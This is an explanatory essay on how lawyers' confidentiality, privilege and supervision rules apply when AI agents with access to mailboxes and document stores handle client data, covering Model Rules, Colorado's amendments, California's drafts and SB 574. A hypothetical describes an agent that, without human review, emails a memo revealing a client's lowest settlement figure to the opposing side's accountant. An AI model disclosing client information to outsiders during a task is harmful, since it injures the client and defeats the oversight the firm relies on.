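# Lawyers' and Accountants' Confidentiality Duties When AI Agents Handle Client Data

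## Confidentiality, privilege and what an AI agent changes

Lawyers and accountants learn sensitive information about their clients, and both professions forbid their members to disclose it. The law of evidence adds a separate protection called privilege, which usually lets a client in a lawsuit refuse to hand over communications with their lawyer. Both protections developed when people handled this information themselves, through conversations, letters and files. Many professionals now also give AI agents access to client files. An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps, uses tools such as email or a document store, and acts without a new instruction for each step. When an agent sends a client's papers to the wrong person, several bodies of law are relevant to who is responsible, and they can lead to different conclusions.

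Bar associations have only recently begun to address AI agents specifically. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced a 2023 version, addresses agents at the request of the state's Supreme Court. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, include a separate guideline on "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". Florida had only a proposed advisory opinion as of December 3, when Robert (2026) reported in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that a committee would vote on it the following week, with a final vote likely in the spring.

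### Three protections

The duty of confidentiality forbids professionals to reveal client information, whoever asks and wherever it came from. For American lawyers, the duty is usually set out in Rule 1.6 of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that the American Bar Association (ABA) drafts and the states adopt with changes. Accountants have their own codes and, for tax work, a federal statute. The official comment in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) extends the lawyers' duty to "all information relating to the representation, whatever its source", and to remarks that reveal no protected facts themselves but could lead someone else to them.

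Attorney-client privilege, a rule of evidence, is narrower than the ethical duty of confidentiality. It lets a client resist compelled disclosure of confidential communications made to obtain legal advice from a lawyer. The privilege belongs to the client, not the lawyer, according to the comments to the D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.6*. A treatise section, *§ 38.02 Professional Responsibility Distinguished*, explains that privilege covers only communications and applies only in legal proceedings, while the ethical duty covers all information and applies everywhere. Privilege rules also vary within the United States. Under *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)* of the federal evidence rules, federal judges mostly apply the common law, but state law governs in civil cases where state law decides the underlying claim.

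Work-product protection, a separate rule, shields one side's lawsuit preparation from the other. The *Federal Rules of Evidence* define it as protection for material "prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial". A lawyer's notes on a weak witness can qualify even if the client never sees them.

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality under the Model Rules covers even information that is generally known or in the public record, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers' Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*. Suppose a restaurant owner's lawyer searches county records and finds an old tax lien on the owner's house that the owner never mentioned. Neither privilege nor work-product protection covers the lien, because it is not a communication between lawyer and client and nobody created it for a lawsuit. The lawyer still may not tell one of the restaurant's suppliers about it.

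The result would be different if a court ordered the lawyer to testify about the lien. Under North Dakota's comment, the lawyer should raise every nonfrivolous objection on the client's behalf, but may comply if those objections fail and the client doesn't seek review. A court order overrides the duty of confidentiality, but privilege, where it applies, is a reason for the court not to issue the order.

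Jurisdictions disagree about how much information the duty covers. A 2009 Nevada ethics opinion, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers' Duty of Confidentiality, Part II*, applies the duty automatically, whether or not the information would embarrass or harm the client. The District of Columbia protects unprivileged information only if the client has asked for secrecy or if disclosure would embarrass or probably hurt the client, and it generally excludes what people in the local community or the trade already know. The lien would probably be protected there too, unless it was already common knowledge locally.

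A firm that tells an agent to avoid documents marked "privileged" protects only a small part of what it must keep confidential, because most confidential information carries no label.

### What can follow from one leak

A single leak can affect the ethical rule, the privilege and work product protection, so Richardson (2022) treats all three together in discussing data breaches at law firms. Different people decide the consequences under each, and they look for different kinds of fault.

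The state's disciplinary authority handles professional discipline, usually under the supervision of the state's highest court. Discipline does not require that the client lost money, but a leak alone does not prove that a lawyer failed to safeguard client data. Under North Dakota's comment, an inadvertent disclosure does not violate the duty to safeguard that data if the lawyer made reasonable efforts to prevent it. In California, the basis for discipline is a "willful violation", according to the State Bar of California's *Purpose and Function of the Rules of Professional Conduct (Rule 1.0)*. Under the rules published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, the sanction for a violation depends on circumstances such as willfulness, seriousness and the lawyer's earlier record.

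The judge in the case where the opponent wants to use the document decides whether privilege has been lost. Disclosure to an outsider usually waives the privilege, which means the protection is lost. Foley & Lardner explain that an inadvertent disclosure in a federal proceeding need not have that effect, and Crowell & Moring's *Protecting the Privilege New Federal Rule of Evidence 502* gives the condition that reasonable steps were taken to protect the privilege. A finding of waiver is not a punishment, and the client loses the protection even if it was the lawyer who was careless.

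Civil courts award damages, and the person suing generally has to show that the professional fell short of the standard of care and that this caused a loss. Professional discipline is separate. According to the ABA's note on the scope of its rules, in the American Inns of Court's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*, breaking a rule does not by itself give anyone a right to sue, though it may be evidence that the lawyer breached the standard of conduct. A finding of malpractice also does not mean that the lawyer violated a rule, according to Quinn and Francis (2019) in *The Interaction Between the Rules of Professional Conduct and Malpractice Actions*. The law firm Blank Rome faced proposed class actions in July 2026 after a cyberattack exposed sensitive personal information. LawFuel's *Simple Human Error Leads to Major Blank Rome Data Breach* (2026) attributes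 the breach in its headline to an ordinary mistake.

Statutory penalties depend on the kind of data exposed. For tax return information, which a preparer receives or produces in connection with preparing a return, federal law has a criminal offense that requires proof of knowing or reckless conduct and a civil penalty that the Internal Revenue Service can impose without that proof. State and federal laws may also require a firm to notify people whose data it has lost. Under North Dakota's comment, such privacy and notification laws are beyond the scope of the ethics rules. A lawyer can therefore comply with Rule 1.6 and still have to notify people or pay a penalty.

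Leben, a law professor and former appellate judge, warns in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession* that lawyers may comply with Rule 1.6 and still lose a privilege argument. Leben also identifies two other sources of limits that firms tend to confuse with the ethics rules. A court's protective order restricts what the parties may do with each other's documents, and a client's contract may forbid particular AI tools.

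### What an agent can do that a chatbot cannot

A lawyer using a chatbot might paste in two paragraphs from a contract, read the reply and decide what to do with it. Client information may leak, because the paragraphs go to the vendor. But the lawyer chose which paragraphs to share, and nothing goes to anyone else until a person sends it.

An AI agent receives a goal and works toward it in a loop. The underlying model proposes a step, such as searching a mailbox or opening a file, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. In a law-firm intake example from National Law Review, an agent detects an incoming email, identifies the sender as a possible new client, creates a folder in the document system and flags the matter for a conflicts check, without anyone typing instructions between steps. Alexander (2025), in *The Birth of AI's Next Generation*,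 describes such systems as pursuing goals independently and asking for human input only when they need it.

Three abilities set an AI agent apart for confidentiality purposes. It has standing access to the mailbox or client files, so it can read documents that nobody picked out for the task. It chooses its tools, and therefore which sources to search. It can also send information out by emailing, sharing a file or filing a form. The State Bar of California draws a similar distinction between an "isolated prompt-based tool" and systems with "persistent or automated access" to large volumes of confidential information. It treats the difference as one of degree, with tools that plug into other applications in between, and wants the lawyer's diligence and supervision to increase with the system's access and autonomy.

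A lawyer using a chatbot decides what to disclose document by document, but with an agent much of that decision happens once, when someone at the firm connects the accounts and sets the permissions. Some sensible advice about AI therefore no longer applies directly. Leben describes a lawyer who must summarize thousands of pages of medical records. She could open a separate workspace, upload only the records the task needs, have the system replace names with pseudonyms, carry only the summaries into her main workspace and delete the temporary project at the end. Nearly all of these precautions assume that a person uploads the records and moves the summaries, so a firm with an agent has to build equivalent precautions into the agent's permissions beforehand.

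### Four ways out for client data

Most firms run the AI model on a vendor's machines, so whatever the agent reads leaves the firm. The State Bar of California warns that AI products often use what people enter to train or refine the system, may share it with third parties, and may store or transmit it insecurely even where they do neither. The riskiest are self-learning tools, which use what users enter to improve later output, possibly for other users. Giving data to a vendor is not automatically a breach, however. The D.C. Bar's comments allow outside data processing if the lawyer chooses the company carefully and warns it to keep the material confidential. But the comments refer to "limited information from client files", and that description is hard to apply to an agent with free access to a mailbox.

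Data can also move between matters without leaving the firm. Lawyers in a firm may ordinarily discuss clients with one another, so an agent that carries a fact from one file to another does not necessarily do harm. It does if the client told the firm to confine the information to particular lawyers, or if the firm has put up an ethical screen, a barrier that keeps one client's information from people working on a conflicting matter. Murray (2026), in *Exposing the Risk Surface of Agentic AI in the Practice of Law*, lists "memory leakage" among the new risks, and DWF's *From prompts to agents how agentic AI challenges legal privilege* advises firms to check whether an agent writes its output back into shared folders. For instance, an agent might draft an offer for client B around a price it found in client A's file, and A's information would leave the firm when B read the draft.

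The most direct way for an agent to disclose client information is to send a message to an outsider. The proposed Florida opinion describes a hypothetical agent with broad access that manages a lawyer's calendar. It could set other agents to review the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and draft agendas. An agenda that an agent drafts from the lawyer's email may contain the line "discuss our fallback offer", and the invitation may go to the other side. The State Bar of California says lawyers must not let an agent send client information externally on its own without safeguards and human review.

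An AI agent typically logs the steps it took, and the log may repeat passages from the documents it read. National Law Review treats these logs as a strategic advantage because a lawyer can use them to show a client or a court how the work was done. DWF lists them as a concern, asking which prompts, reasoning and activity the firm retains. A log can clear a lawyer, but it is also a second copy of client information, often kept where nobody thinks to look, and an opponent, a regulator or the client may later demand to see it. Clients create such records too, and the Florida proposal would have lawyers warn them that their prompts, files and chat histories with an outside provider may not be privileged.

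### The misdirected file

In a hypothetical case, a three-lawyer firm represents client A, who is suing a former business partner over the value of A's share in their company. The firm also prepares A's tax return. An associate handles the lawsuit under a partner's supervision. The firm has bought an AI agent from a software vendor and given it standing access to the associate's mailbox and the firm's document store, with permission to send email from her address. The product has an approval point, where the agent must stop until a person allows the action, but this setting is off by default and the firm never turned it on. The vendor's terms prohibit training on the firm's data. A's engagement letter contains one general sentence saying that the firm may use AI tools.

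The other side's accountant has promised, with the agreement of that side's lawyer, to send the firm a depreciation schedule, but it has not arrived. The associate tells the agent to chase the missing document and goes into a meeting. The agent finds the accountant's address in her mailbox and searches the document store for the schedule. The best match is a draft memo to A that mentions the schedule on its second page. The agent writes a reminder to the accountant, attaches the memo for reference and sends it.

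The memo works out the tax A would owe at various settlement figures, using numbers that A supplied for the unfiled return. It also gives the associate's view of the weak points in A's case and the lowest sum A would accept. This one attachment therefore contains confidential information, legal advice, preparation for a lawsuit and tax return information. The vendor's log now holds several passages from the memo. Every step the agent took was within the permissions the firm had given it, and no one broke into anything. An accounting firm could send a similar memo in the same way, and its accountants would answer under their own professional codes.

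Several people and companies might be held responsible for the email. The associate gave the instruction but never saw the message. The partner was responsible for supervising her work, and perhaps the agent's too. The vendor shipped the product with the approval step turned off, and the firm chose the product, connected it to all its systems and left that setting unchanged. Client A could also bear some responsibility because it signed a letter allowing AI tools, though it was A's own lowest acceptable figure that the email sent to the other side.

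## The binding rules for lawyers

The associate who sent the agent to find the missing schedule and the partner who supervised her are bound first by their own state's version of the ABA Model Rules. The state's highest court usually adopts these rules, and their structure is much the same across the country, so lawyers generally refer to them by the ABA's numbers.

These rules assume that people do the work. A New York City Bar Association committee wants a national AI framework built into them, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Colorado has amended its rules and California is drafting amendments, but both sets of changes mostly restate existing duties. The general rules therefore still govern most questions about AI agents.

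### Confidentiality and competence

Model Rule 1.6 contains two obligations. Under paragraph (a), a lawyer may not reveal information about a client's representation without the client's informed consent. This doesn't apply to disclosures that the client has impliedly authorized by asking the lawyer to do the work, or to those that paragraph (b) permits. Paragraph (b) allows disclosure for purposes such as preventing someone's death or obeying a court order, and it doesn't cover accidental leaks. Paragraph (c), which the ABA added in 2012, requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent inadvertent or unauthorized disclosure of client information and unauthorized access to it.

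Implied authorization covers much everyday work. A lawyer who hires an expert to value a business can send the expert the client's ledgers without asking the client each time. But the authorization covers only disclosures appropriate to the representation, and the client can narrow it.

The official comment lists five factors for judging whether a lawyer's efforts were reasonable:

- the sensitivity of the information
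- the likelihood of disclosure without additional safeguards
- the cost of those safeguards
- the difficulty of putting them in place
- the extent to which they would get in the way of representing clients, for example by making an important piece of software too hard to use

The list is not exhaustive. A client may demand stricter measures than the rule does, or may give informed consent to weaker ones.

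These factors don't set a fixed minimum, so a firm can't satisfy the rule by buying a particular product. An agent changes the second factor most. A lawyer who sends twenty emails a day has twenty chances to notice a wrong attachment, while an agent with permission to send may send hundreds that nobody checks. The fifth factor supports letting an agent search and open files without approval, because a lawyer who had to approve each step would gain little from using one. It gives much weaker support for leaving outgoing messages unchecked, since they are far fewer than searches and opened files, and mistakes in them do the most direct damage.

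Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the representation reasonably needs. Under Comment 8, lawyers should also keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. A lawyer who doesn't know that a product can send email by itself can't judge how likely a disclosure is, so reasonable efforts under Rule 1.6(c) require some knowledge of what an agent can access and do. The duty of competence doesn't require a lawyer to understand how a language model works internally.

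### Supervision and fault

Rule 5.1 covers lawyers who manage or supervise other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 applies nearly the same scheme to those who manage or supervise nonlawyers. Partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures that give reasonable assurance of proper conduct. A lawyer who directly supervises someone must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations.

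Under Rule 5.3(c), a lawyer is responsible for a nonlawyer's conduct if the lawyer ordered it, or ratified it while knowing specifically what it was. A manager or direct supervisor is also responsible if they knew of the conduct "at a time when its consequences can be avoided or mitigated" and failed to take reasonable remedial action. Rule 1.0 defines knowledge as actual knowledge, which a disciplinary authority may infer from the circumstances.

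Rule 5.3(c) does not make a lawyer responsible for a helper's act simply because the helper works for the lawyer. Discipline depends on the lawyer's own fault. Civil law is often harsher, since an employer may have to pay for harm that an employee causes on the job even if the employer was careful. Under the comments to Rule 5.1, a supervised lawyer's misconduct may show that the supervisor failed to supervise, even if the supervisor neither directed the misconduct nor knew about it.

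For example, suppose a paralegal with proper training and clear instructions still forwards a client's file to a friend. The supervising lawyer finds out the next morning and immediately gets the friend to delete it. That lawyer has probably not violated any rule. But if the firm had never told the paralegal that client files are confidential, its managers would have violated Rule 5.3(a) before the paralegal forwarded anything. Similarly, a firm that gives an agent unlimited permission to send client documents may be in breach even before the agent makes a mistake.

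### Whether software can be a "person"

Rule 5.3 applies to a nonlawyer whom a lawyer employs, retains or is associated with, and it refers to "the person's conduct". An AI vendor fits this description, because a firm retains the company and the company is a legal person. The agent itself fits badly, because nobody employs software in the ordinary sense and it faces no career consequences if it ignores an instruction.

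In 2012 the BA changed the rule's title from "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance". It also added comments about help from outside the firm, such as a company that builds a document database for a lawsuit or an internet-based service that stores client information. How thoroughly a lawyer must check such a service depends on factors including the provider's experience and reputation, the kind of service, and the contract terms that protect client information.

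People who want to treat an AI agent as a kind of assistant can point to the new title and to the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, which applies the supervisory rules to lawyers' use of generative AI. But the 2012 changes only partly support this view, because a person or company provides the service in each of the comment's examples, and the ABA left the word "person" in the rule itself. California's version still has the older title, which uses "Assistants".

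If the agent counts as a nonlawyer assistant, the lawyer must supervise it under Rule 5.3(b) and is responsible for its acts only under the conditions in Rule 5.3(c). If the agent is a tool, Rule 5.3 covers the vendor and any staff who use the product, and any email the agent sends is one the lawyer sent using software, as when an email program fills in the wrong address. The lawyer therefore couldn't argue that somebody else made the disclosure.

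The second reading is probably only slightly stricter than the first. A disciplinary authority could argue that the agent's email violates paragraph (a) of Rule 1.6 however careful the lawyer was, because the comment that protects a lawyer who made reasonable efforts excuses only a violation of paragraph (c). But every accidental leak would then violate paragraph (a), which would leave the comment with almost no purpose. The tool reading fits the text better, but under either reading the main question is whether the lawyer took reasonable care in setting up and monitoring the agent.

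### Ethical screens and agents that search the whole firm

The rules on conflicts of interest limit what a firm's lawyers may do with the client information they hold. Under Rule 1.9, a lawyer may not reveal a former client's information, or use it to that client's disadvantage unless it has become generally known. Rule 1.18 gives similar protection to prospective clients, who consult a lawyer about representation but may never hire that lawyer. Rule 1.10 generally treats a firm as one lawyer, so if a conflict with a former client keeps one of its lawyers out of a case, the others usually can't take it either.

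An ethical screen can avoid this result in some cases. Rule 1.0(k) defines screening as isolating a lawyer from any participation in a matter, through timely procedures that are "reasonably adequate under the circumstances" to protect the information. Suppose a lawyer who defended a manufacturer moves to a firm whose client is suing it. Under Model Rule 1.10, the new firm can keep the case if it screens her promptly, gives her no part of the fee and sends the manufacturer written notice describing the screen. The manufacturer can ask the lawyer and the firm to certify at reasonable intervals that they are complying. Some states don't allow a firm to keep a case this way without the former client's consent.

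The comments suggest keeping the screened lawyer away from the firm's files on the matter, including electronic ones, and telling everyone else not to discuss it with her. People can follow these instructions because they know which matter they are working on and whom they are talking to. An agent that searches all of the firm's data looks for whatever seems relevant to its task. If a colleague asks it how the manufacturer tends to settle, the best answer may be in the new lawyer's mailbox, in an old message to her former client. The agent could put that answer into a memo without anyone deliberately breaching the screen. In June 2026, Rhode Island issued an order and guidelines that address screens and AI tools.

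A screen can be inadequate even if no information has gotten through it. The definition in Rule 1.0(k) concerns the quality of the procedures, so if a firm leaves an agent with access to both sides of the screen, the former client can cite that access in asking a court to disqualify the firm. The firm may also find it hard to certify compliance if it can't tell which files the agent has read, and a certificate covering only the human lawyers would omit the agent, the only participant with access to everything.

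Rule 1.18 sometimes allows a firm to continue acting against a prospective client who consulted one of its lawyers. One condition is that the lawyer took reasonable measures to avoid learning more than was necessary to decide whether to accept the case. A careful receptionist would ask only for the names of the people involved and a one-line description. An AI intake agent with access to the firm's inbox might read a forty-page account of the dispute, summarize it and save the summary in a shared folder before the conflicts check shows that the firm already represents the other side.

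The wording of these rules leaves open whether a lawyer has "learned" something that only the firm's agent has read. It is safer for a firm to assume that its lawyers have access to anything they can retrieve by asking the agent. A screen alone doesn't allow a firm to represent two current clients against each other, so better access controls would not solve every conflict.

### Colorado's amendments

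On January 8, 2026, Colorado became the first American jurisdiction to amend its lawyer ethics rules specifically to address AI. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court asked its standing committee on the rules to consider changes after courts began finding invented citations in filings. A subcommittee reviewed the rules one by one and tried to avoid wording that would need frequent amendment as the technology changed. After a public hearing, the court approved the committee's recommendations without changes.

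The most relevant addition is paragraph [20A] in the introductory part of the rules, under which a lawyer who uses technology "directly or indirectly" in providing legal services "may be held accountable for a resulting violation of these Rules". The court also added a comment to Rule 1.1 listing other rules that AI can affect, including those on confidentiality, supervisory lawyers and nonlawyer assistance. A smaller change aligned Colorado's comment on technological competence with the ABA's.

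Colorado Lawyer describes the amendments as "modest and neutral", which seems right. Its authors include a justice of the court and the chair of the subcommittee, who both took part in the work. Under paragraph [20A], a lawyer can't excuse a violation by saying that the software did it, and "indirectly" is broad enough to include an agent that acts hours after the lawyer's last instruction. But the paragraph does not make a lawyer liable for a leak alone, because the lawyer must still have violated one of the rules. A Colorado lawyer whose agent discloses a file despite reasonable precautions has the same defense under Rule 1.6 as before.

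### California's draft comments

In a letter of August 22, 2025, the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving principles from its 2023 guidance on generative AI into the enforceable rules, and asked it to consider additional guidance on agents. The State Bar's ethics committee (COPRAC) approved a first draft on March 13, 2026. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the draft changed the comments to six rules, covering competence, communication with clients, confidentiality, candor toward courts, and the supervision of lawyers and nonlawyers.

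The key change for confidentiality is a new definition of "reveal". Under the March text, as quoted in LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), a lawyer reveals information by exposing it to a technological system if doing so creates a "material risk" that it will be accessed, retained or used in a way that is inconsistent with the duty of confidentiality. The risk may come from the system itself or from another user. A lawyer could therefore violate the rule by putting client information into an unsuitable tool, even if no one else ever saw it.

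COPRAC revised the draft on June 12, after the first round of comments. According to the State Bar of California's June notice, the definition now requires a "substantial risk". The notice also lists what a lawyer should consider: how the technology works, whether it retains data or uses it for training, what security it has, and whether unauthorized users or third parties could get access. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) describes the revision as raising the threshold for confidentiality violations.

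The change from "material" to "substantial" raises the threshold, because a risk can be material without being substantial. The Model Rules define "substantial", when it refers to degree, as "a material matter of clear and weighty importance", and California's rules use nearly the same definition. A small chance that a vendor's employee will read a client's file during maintenance might have counted under the March wording but not under the June wording. The definition also matters more in California than it would elsewhere, because California's Rule 1.6 has no counterpart to the ABA's paragraph (c) on reasonable efforts.

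The June draft was open for comment until August 6, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page now lists another comment period for the AI amendments, ending on January 12, 2027. The California Supreme Court will make the final decision, so the wording may change again and the amendments do not bind lawyers yet.

In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* (2026), Stephens, who works for the legal-services company Steno, objects that the drafts never use the term "agentic AI" although the court had raised the subject. He argues that the duty to verify an AI tool's "output" fits a chatbot but not a system that takes many steps. Lawyers may miss earlier errors if they check only the final product, but if they must check every step, they may as well do the work themselves. He also asks who supervises an agent that runs overnight.

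Part of this criticism is out of date. In July, Stephens quoted the March draft's wording on verifying output, which COPRAC had already replaced. The June comment to Rule 1.1 requires professional judgment over "all aspects" of the use of technology, including inputs and outputs, which is broad enough to cover the permissions a firm gives an agent. COPRAC did not ignore the court's request either, since a State Bar of California staff report presents the updated 2026 guidance as a direct response to it.

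LawNext gives another answer, that the drafts cover agents implicitly through the rules on competence and supervision. This works better for the addition to Rule 5.1 than for the addition to Rule 5.3. The Rule 5.1 addition would require managers to have policies on AI, and a sensible policy would cover agents. The Rule 5.3 addition concerns nonlawyer staff who use AI. It would direct a lawyer to instruct a paralegal about an agent, but it adds nothing about controlling the agent.

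Morris (2026) makes a better version of the objection in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*. Morris, a law-firm partner writing in a personal capacity, supports the June definition of "reveal" but argues that the supervision drafts regulate the people who use AI systems without describing reasonable controls for systems that act. He also thinks "all aspects" is too broad because a lawyer might take it to include hidden computations that nobody can inspect. He proposes review in proportion to risk.

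This gap matters more for confidentiality than for accuracy. A lawyer can correct a bad brief before filing it, so a final check protects the client fairly well even if the agent made mistakes. But if an agent emails a file to the wrong person, a final check comes too late to prevent the harm. Stephens describes a possible exception under which checking the final output would be enough, which would be a poor rule for agents that can send messages. Florida's proposed advisory opinion is more direct. Robert reports that it names activities agents should never carry out, such as taking depositions and negotiating claims.

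### Senate Bill 574

While COPRAC was revising its drafts, the California legislature passed Senate Bill 574 on the same subject. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*). The bill adds section 6068.1 to the state's Business and Professions Code (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 574*). California lawyers will therefore have binding AI-specific duties before the court has decided on the ethics rules.

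The law's confidentiality provision prohibits entering confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into a generative AI system unless access to what the lawyer enters is limited to the lawyer and to people whom the lawyer has authorized and who have obligations to protect its confidentiality. This is narrower than a ban on entering any client information, although summaries of the law can make it look like one. Earlier versions referred to "public" AI systems, as the digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show. The legislature dropped that word, so a paid business product doesn't qualify merely because it isn't open to the public. A firm has to know who at the vendor can see its data and what confidentiality obligations those people have.

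COPRAC's June draft would have lawyers weigh the risk of misuse, whereas the statute sets a pass-or-fail condition on access. A product with excellent security could pose little risk under the draft and still fail the statute's condition if the vendor's contractors can read client data without a duty to keep it confidential.

The statute's verbs fit chatbots better than agents. A lawyer who pastes a paragraph into a chat window clearly enters it, but a lawyer who connects a mailbox to an agent enters nothing in the everyday sense, because the agent later fetches the messages itself. A court seems more likely to treat connecting the mailbox as entering its contents than to read the prohibition narrowly, since a narrow reading would exempt the products with access to the most information.

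The law also provides that "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." It doesn't define "delegate", which Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) criticized before the bill passed. According to Carolino, the law firm Holland & Knight reads the provision as allowing AI to help with research, drafting, correspondence and similar work while lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgment. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the measure as stopping lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work". The statute doesn't include the word "fully", and a press notice can't change that, but both interpretations suggest that lawyers can use AI for routine tasks.

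Section 6068.1 also requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to check AI output, and to disclose to the court their use of generative AI for all documents they submit. It sets no penalty of its own. It preserves the existing duty of reasonable competence and diligence, so a lawyer who meets the access condition can still violate that duty by using the system carelessly.

### The misdirected file under these rules

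The memo the agent attached was information relating to A's representation, and A had not given informed consent to its disclosure. Such consent requires the lawyer to explain the material risks and reasonable alternatives, and one general sentence about AI tools in an engagement letter explains neither. A had impliedly authorized the reminder, because following up on a promised document is an ordinary part of a lawsuit. That authorization can't extend to the attachment, which revealed to the other side the lowest sum A would accept.

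The main issue is therefore whether the firm made reasonable efforts, and the factors in the comment to Rule 1.6 weigh against it. Few documents in a lawsuit are more sensitive than this memo. The agent could read the whole document store and send email without approval, so a disclosure of some kind was quite likely. The product already included an approval point, which the firm could have switched on at little or no cost. Reviewing each outgoing message would have been a small burden on the associate compared with the harm it would have prevented. The firm might have had an argument if it had considered the setting and rejected it for good reasons, but nothing in the facts suggests anyone considered it.

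The partner is the most exposed. As a manager of the firm, the partner had to make reasonable efforts to put suitable measures in place and, as the associate's supervisor, to ensure that she followed the rules. These duties apply whether or not the agent is a "person", because Rule 5.1 covers supervision of the associate and Rule 1.6 covers protection of the file. The partner neither ordered the email nor knew about it, so would not be responsible for it under Rule 5.3(c).

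The associate ordered a reminder, not the disclosure of a memo. But she still has her own duties of competence and reasonable care, and she let a system send messages from her address without checking what it could attach. Rule 5.2 protects a junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. It would have helped her if she had asked about the approval setting and the partner had given a defensible reason for leaving it off, but nobody asked.

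Once either lawyer notices the email, the lawyers also need to try to limit the harm, for instance by asking the accountant to delete the memo unread and contacting the other side's lawyer. Under Rule 4.4(b), a lawyer who receives a document and realizes it was sent by mistake must promptly tell the sender. The accountant has no such duty under the lawyers' rules, and the opposing lawyer has one only if the memo reaches that lawyer.

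In Colorado, paragraph [20A] would prevent either lawyer from blaming the software, but the analysis would otherwise be the same. California's new provisions would add little. The vendor doesn't train on the firm's data, which helps the firm under the June definition of "reveal". Under Senate Bill 574, the firm would also need to show that everyone with access to the data had to keep it confidential, which a promise not to train on it doesn't establish. Both provisions mainly concern information going into an AI system, while A's loss came from what the agent sent out. The ban on delegating the practice of law probably doesn't apply, because asking for a missing schedule is routine correspondence.

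The rules of professional conduct apply to lawyers, so no disciplinary authority can punish the vendor for shipping the product with the approval point switched off. Most states also discipline individual lawyers rather than their firms, although New York's rules impose some duties on firms directly. The vendor's default setting could still come up in a disciplinary case as something the partner should have checked before connecting the agent to the firm's files.

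## Ethics opinions from cloud storage to agents

The rules of professional conduct require reasonable efforts but don't specify what those efforts are for a particular product. Bar ethics committees try to fill this gap with advisory opinions, which explain how the rules apply to a set of real or hypothetical facts. Committees write these opinions outside disciplinary and court proceedings.

Most of these opinions are not binding. Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* describes ABA formal opinions as persuasive and warns that state bars and courts may take a different approach. Florida's 2024 opinion on generative AI is "not the basis for action by grievance committees" (quoted in RumbergerKirk's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Opinions from Minnesota's board guide lawyers but do not bind the state's supreme court,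 according to FindLaw's *The Legal Force and Effect of Opinions*. In Georgia, however, an advisory opinion became binding on every member of the state bar when the state's supreme court approved it on August 11, 2026, according to the State Bar of Georgia's *Formal Advisory Opinion No. 24-1 Issued Pursuant to Bar Rule 4-403* (2026).

A nonbinding opinion can still matter in a disciplinary case. The authority has to prove that the lawyer broke a rule, and following published advice is good evidence of reasonable efforts. A lawyer who ignored that advice will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

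States sometimes reject the ABA's view of client consent. In Formal Opinion 511R (2024), the ABA's ethics committee concluded that lawyers need informed consent before asking for advice on a listserv, an email discussion group, if readers could probably work out the client's identity or situation. The Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board declined to apply that opinion because Minnesota's Rule 1.6, much like the District of Columbia's, is more permissive about unprivileged information. A state with similar wording could also decline to apply an ABA opinion on consent to AI tools.

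### From email to the cloud

Ethics committees usually approach a new technology by comparing it with an older one. In Formal Opinion 99-413 (1999), the ABA committee compared unencrypted email with the telephone and postal mail. It concluded that lawyers could use email for most client information because, although someone might intercept a message, interception was illegal and lawyers could reasonably expect privacy. Lawyers were to consult the client before emailing highly sensitive material.

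Formal Opinion 08-451, from 2008, allowed lawyers to outsource legal and support work, including to other countries, as long as they remained responsible for the result. The committee suggested checking a provider's references, its staff's backgrounds and the security of its premises and computers. Lawyers have implied authorization to share client information within their firm, but the committee did not extend it to outsiders whom the firm doesn't effectively supervise and control. A typical outsourcing arrangement therefore needed the client's informed consent.

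The state opinions on cloud storage were less strict about consent and put more emphasis on checking the vendor. New York State's Opinion 842, from 2010, allowed lawyers to keep client files with an online provider if they took reasonable care. Reasonable care could include making sure the provider had an enforceable duty of confidentiality and would tell the lawyer about any subpoena for the data, looking into its security, and finding out whether it could delete the files or move them elsewhere. Iowa's Opinion 11-01 raised the question of whether lawyers could still get to their files after a dispute with the vendor.

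Washington's 2012 cloud opinion advised lawyers to compare a vendor's promises with industry practice and check its record of keeping them. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) applies that advice to AI tools. Like the 2012 opinion, it also advises lawyers to review a vendor again at suitable intervals and to get technical help if they can't evaluate the vendor themselves.

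The ABA committee revisited email in Formal Opinion 477R (2017). Unencrypted messages remained acceptable for routine matters, but lawyers now had to decide case by case how to protect messages, with stronger protection for more sensitive information. Formal Opinion 483 (2018) set out what lawyers must do after a data breach, including when they must tell clients.

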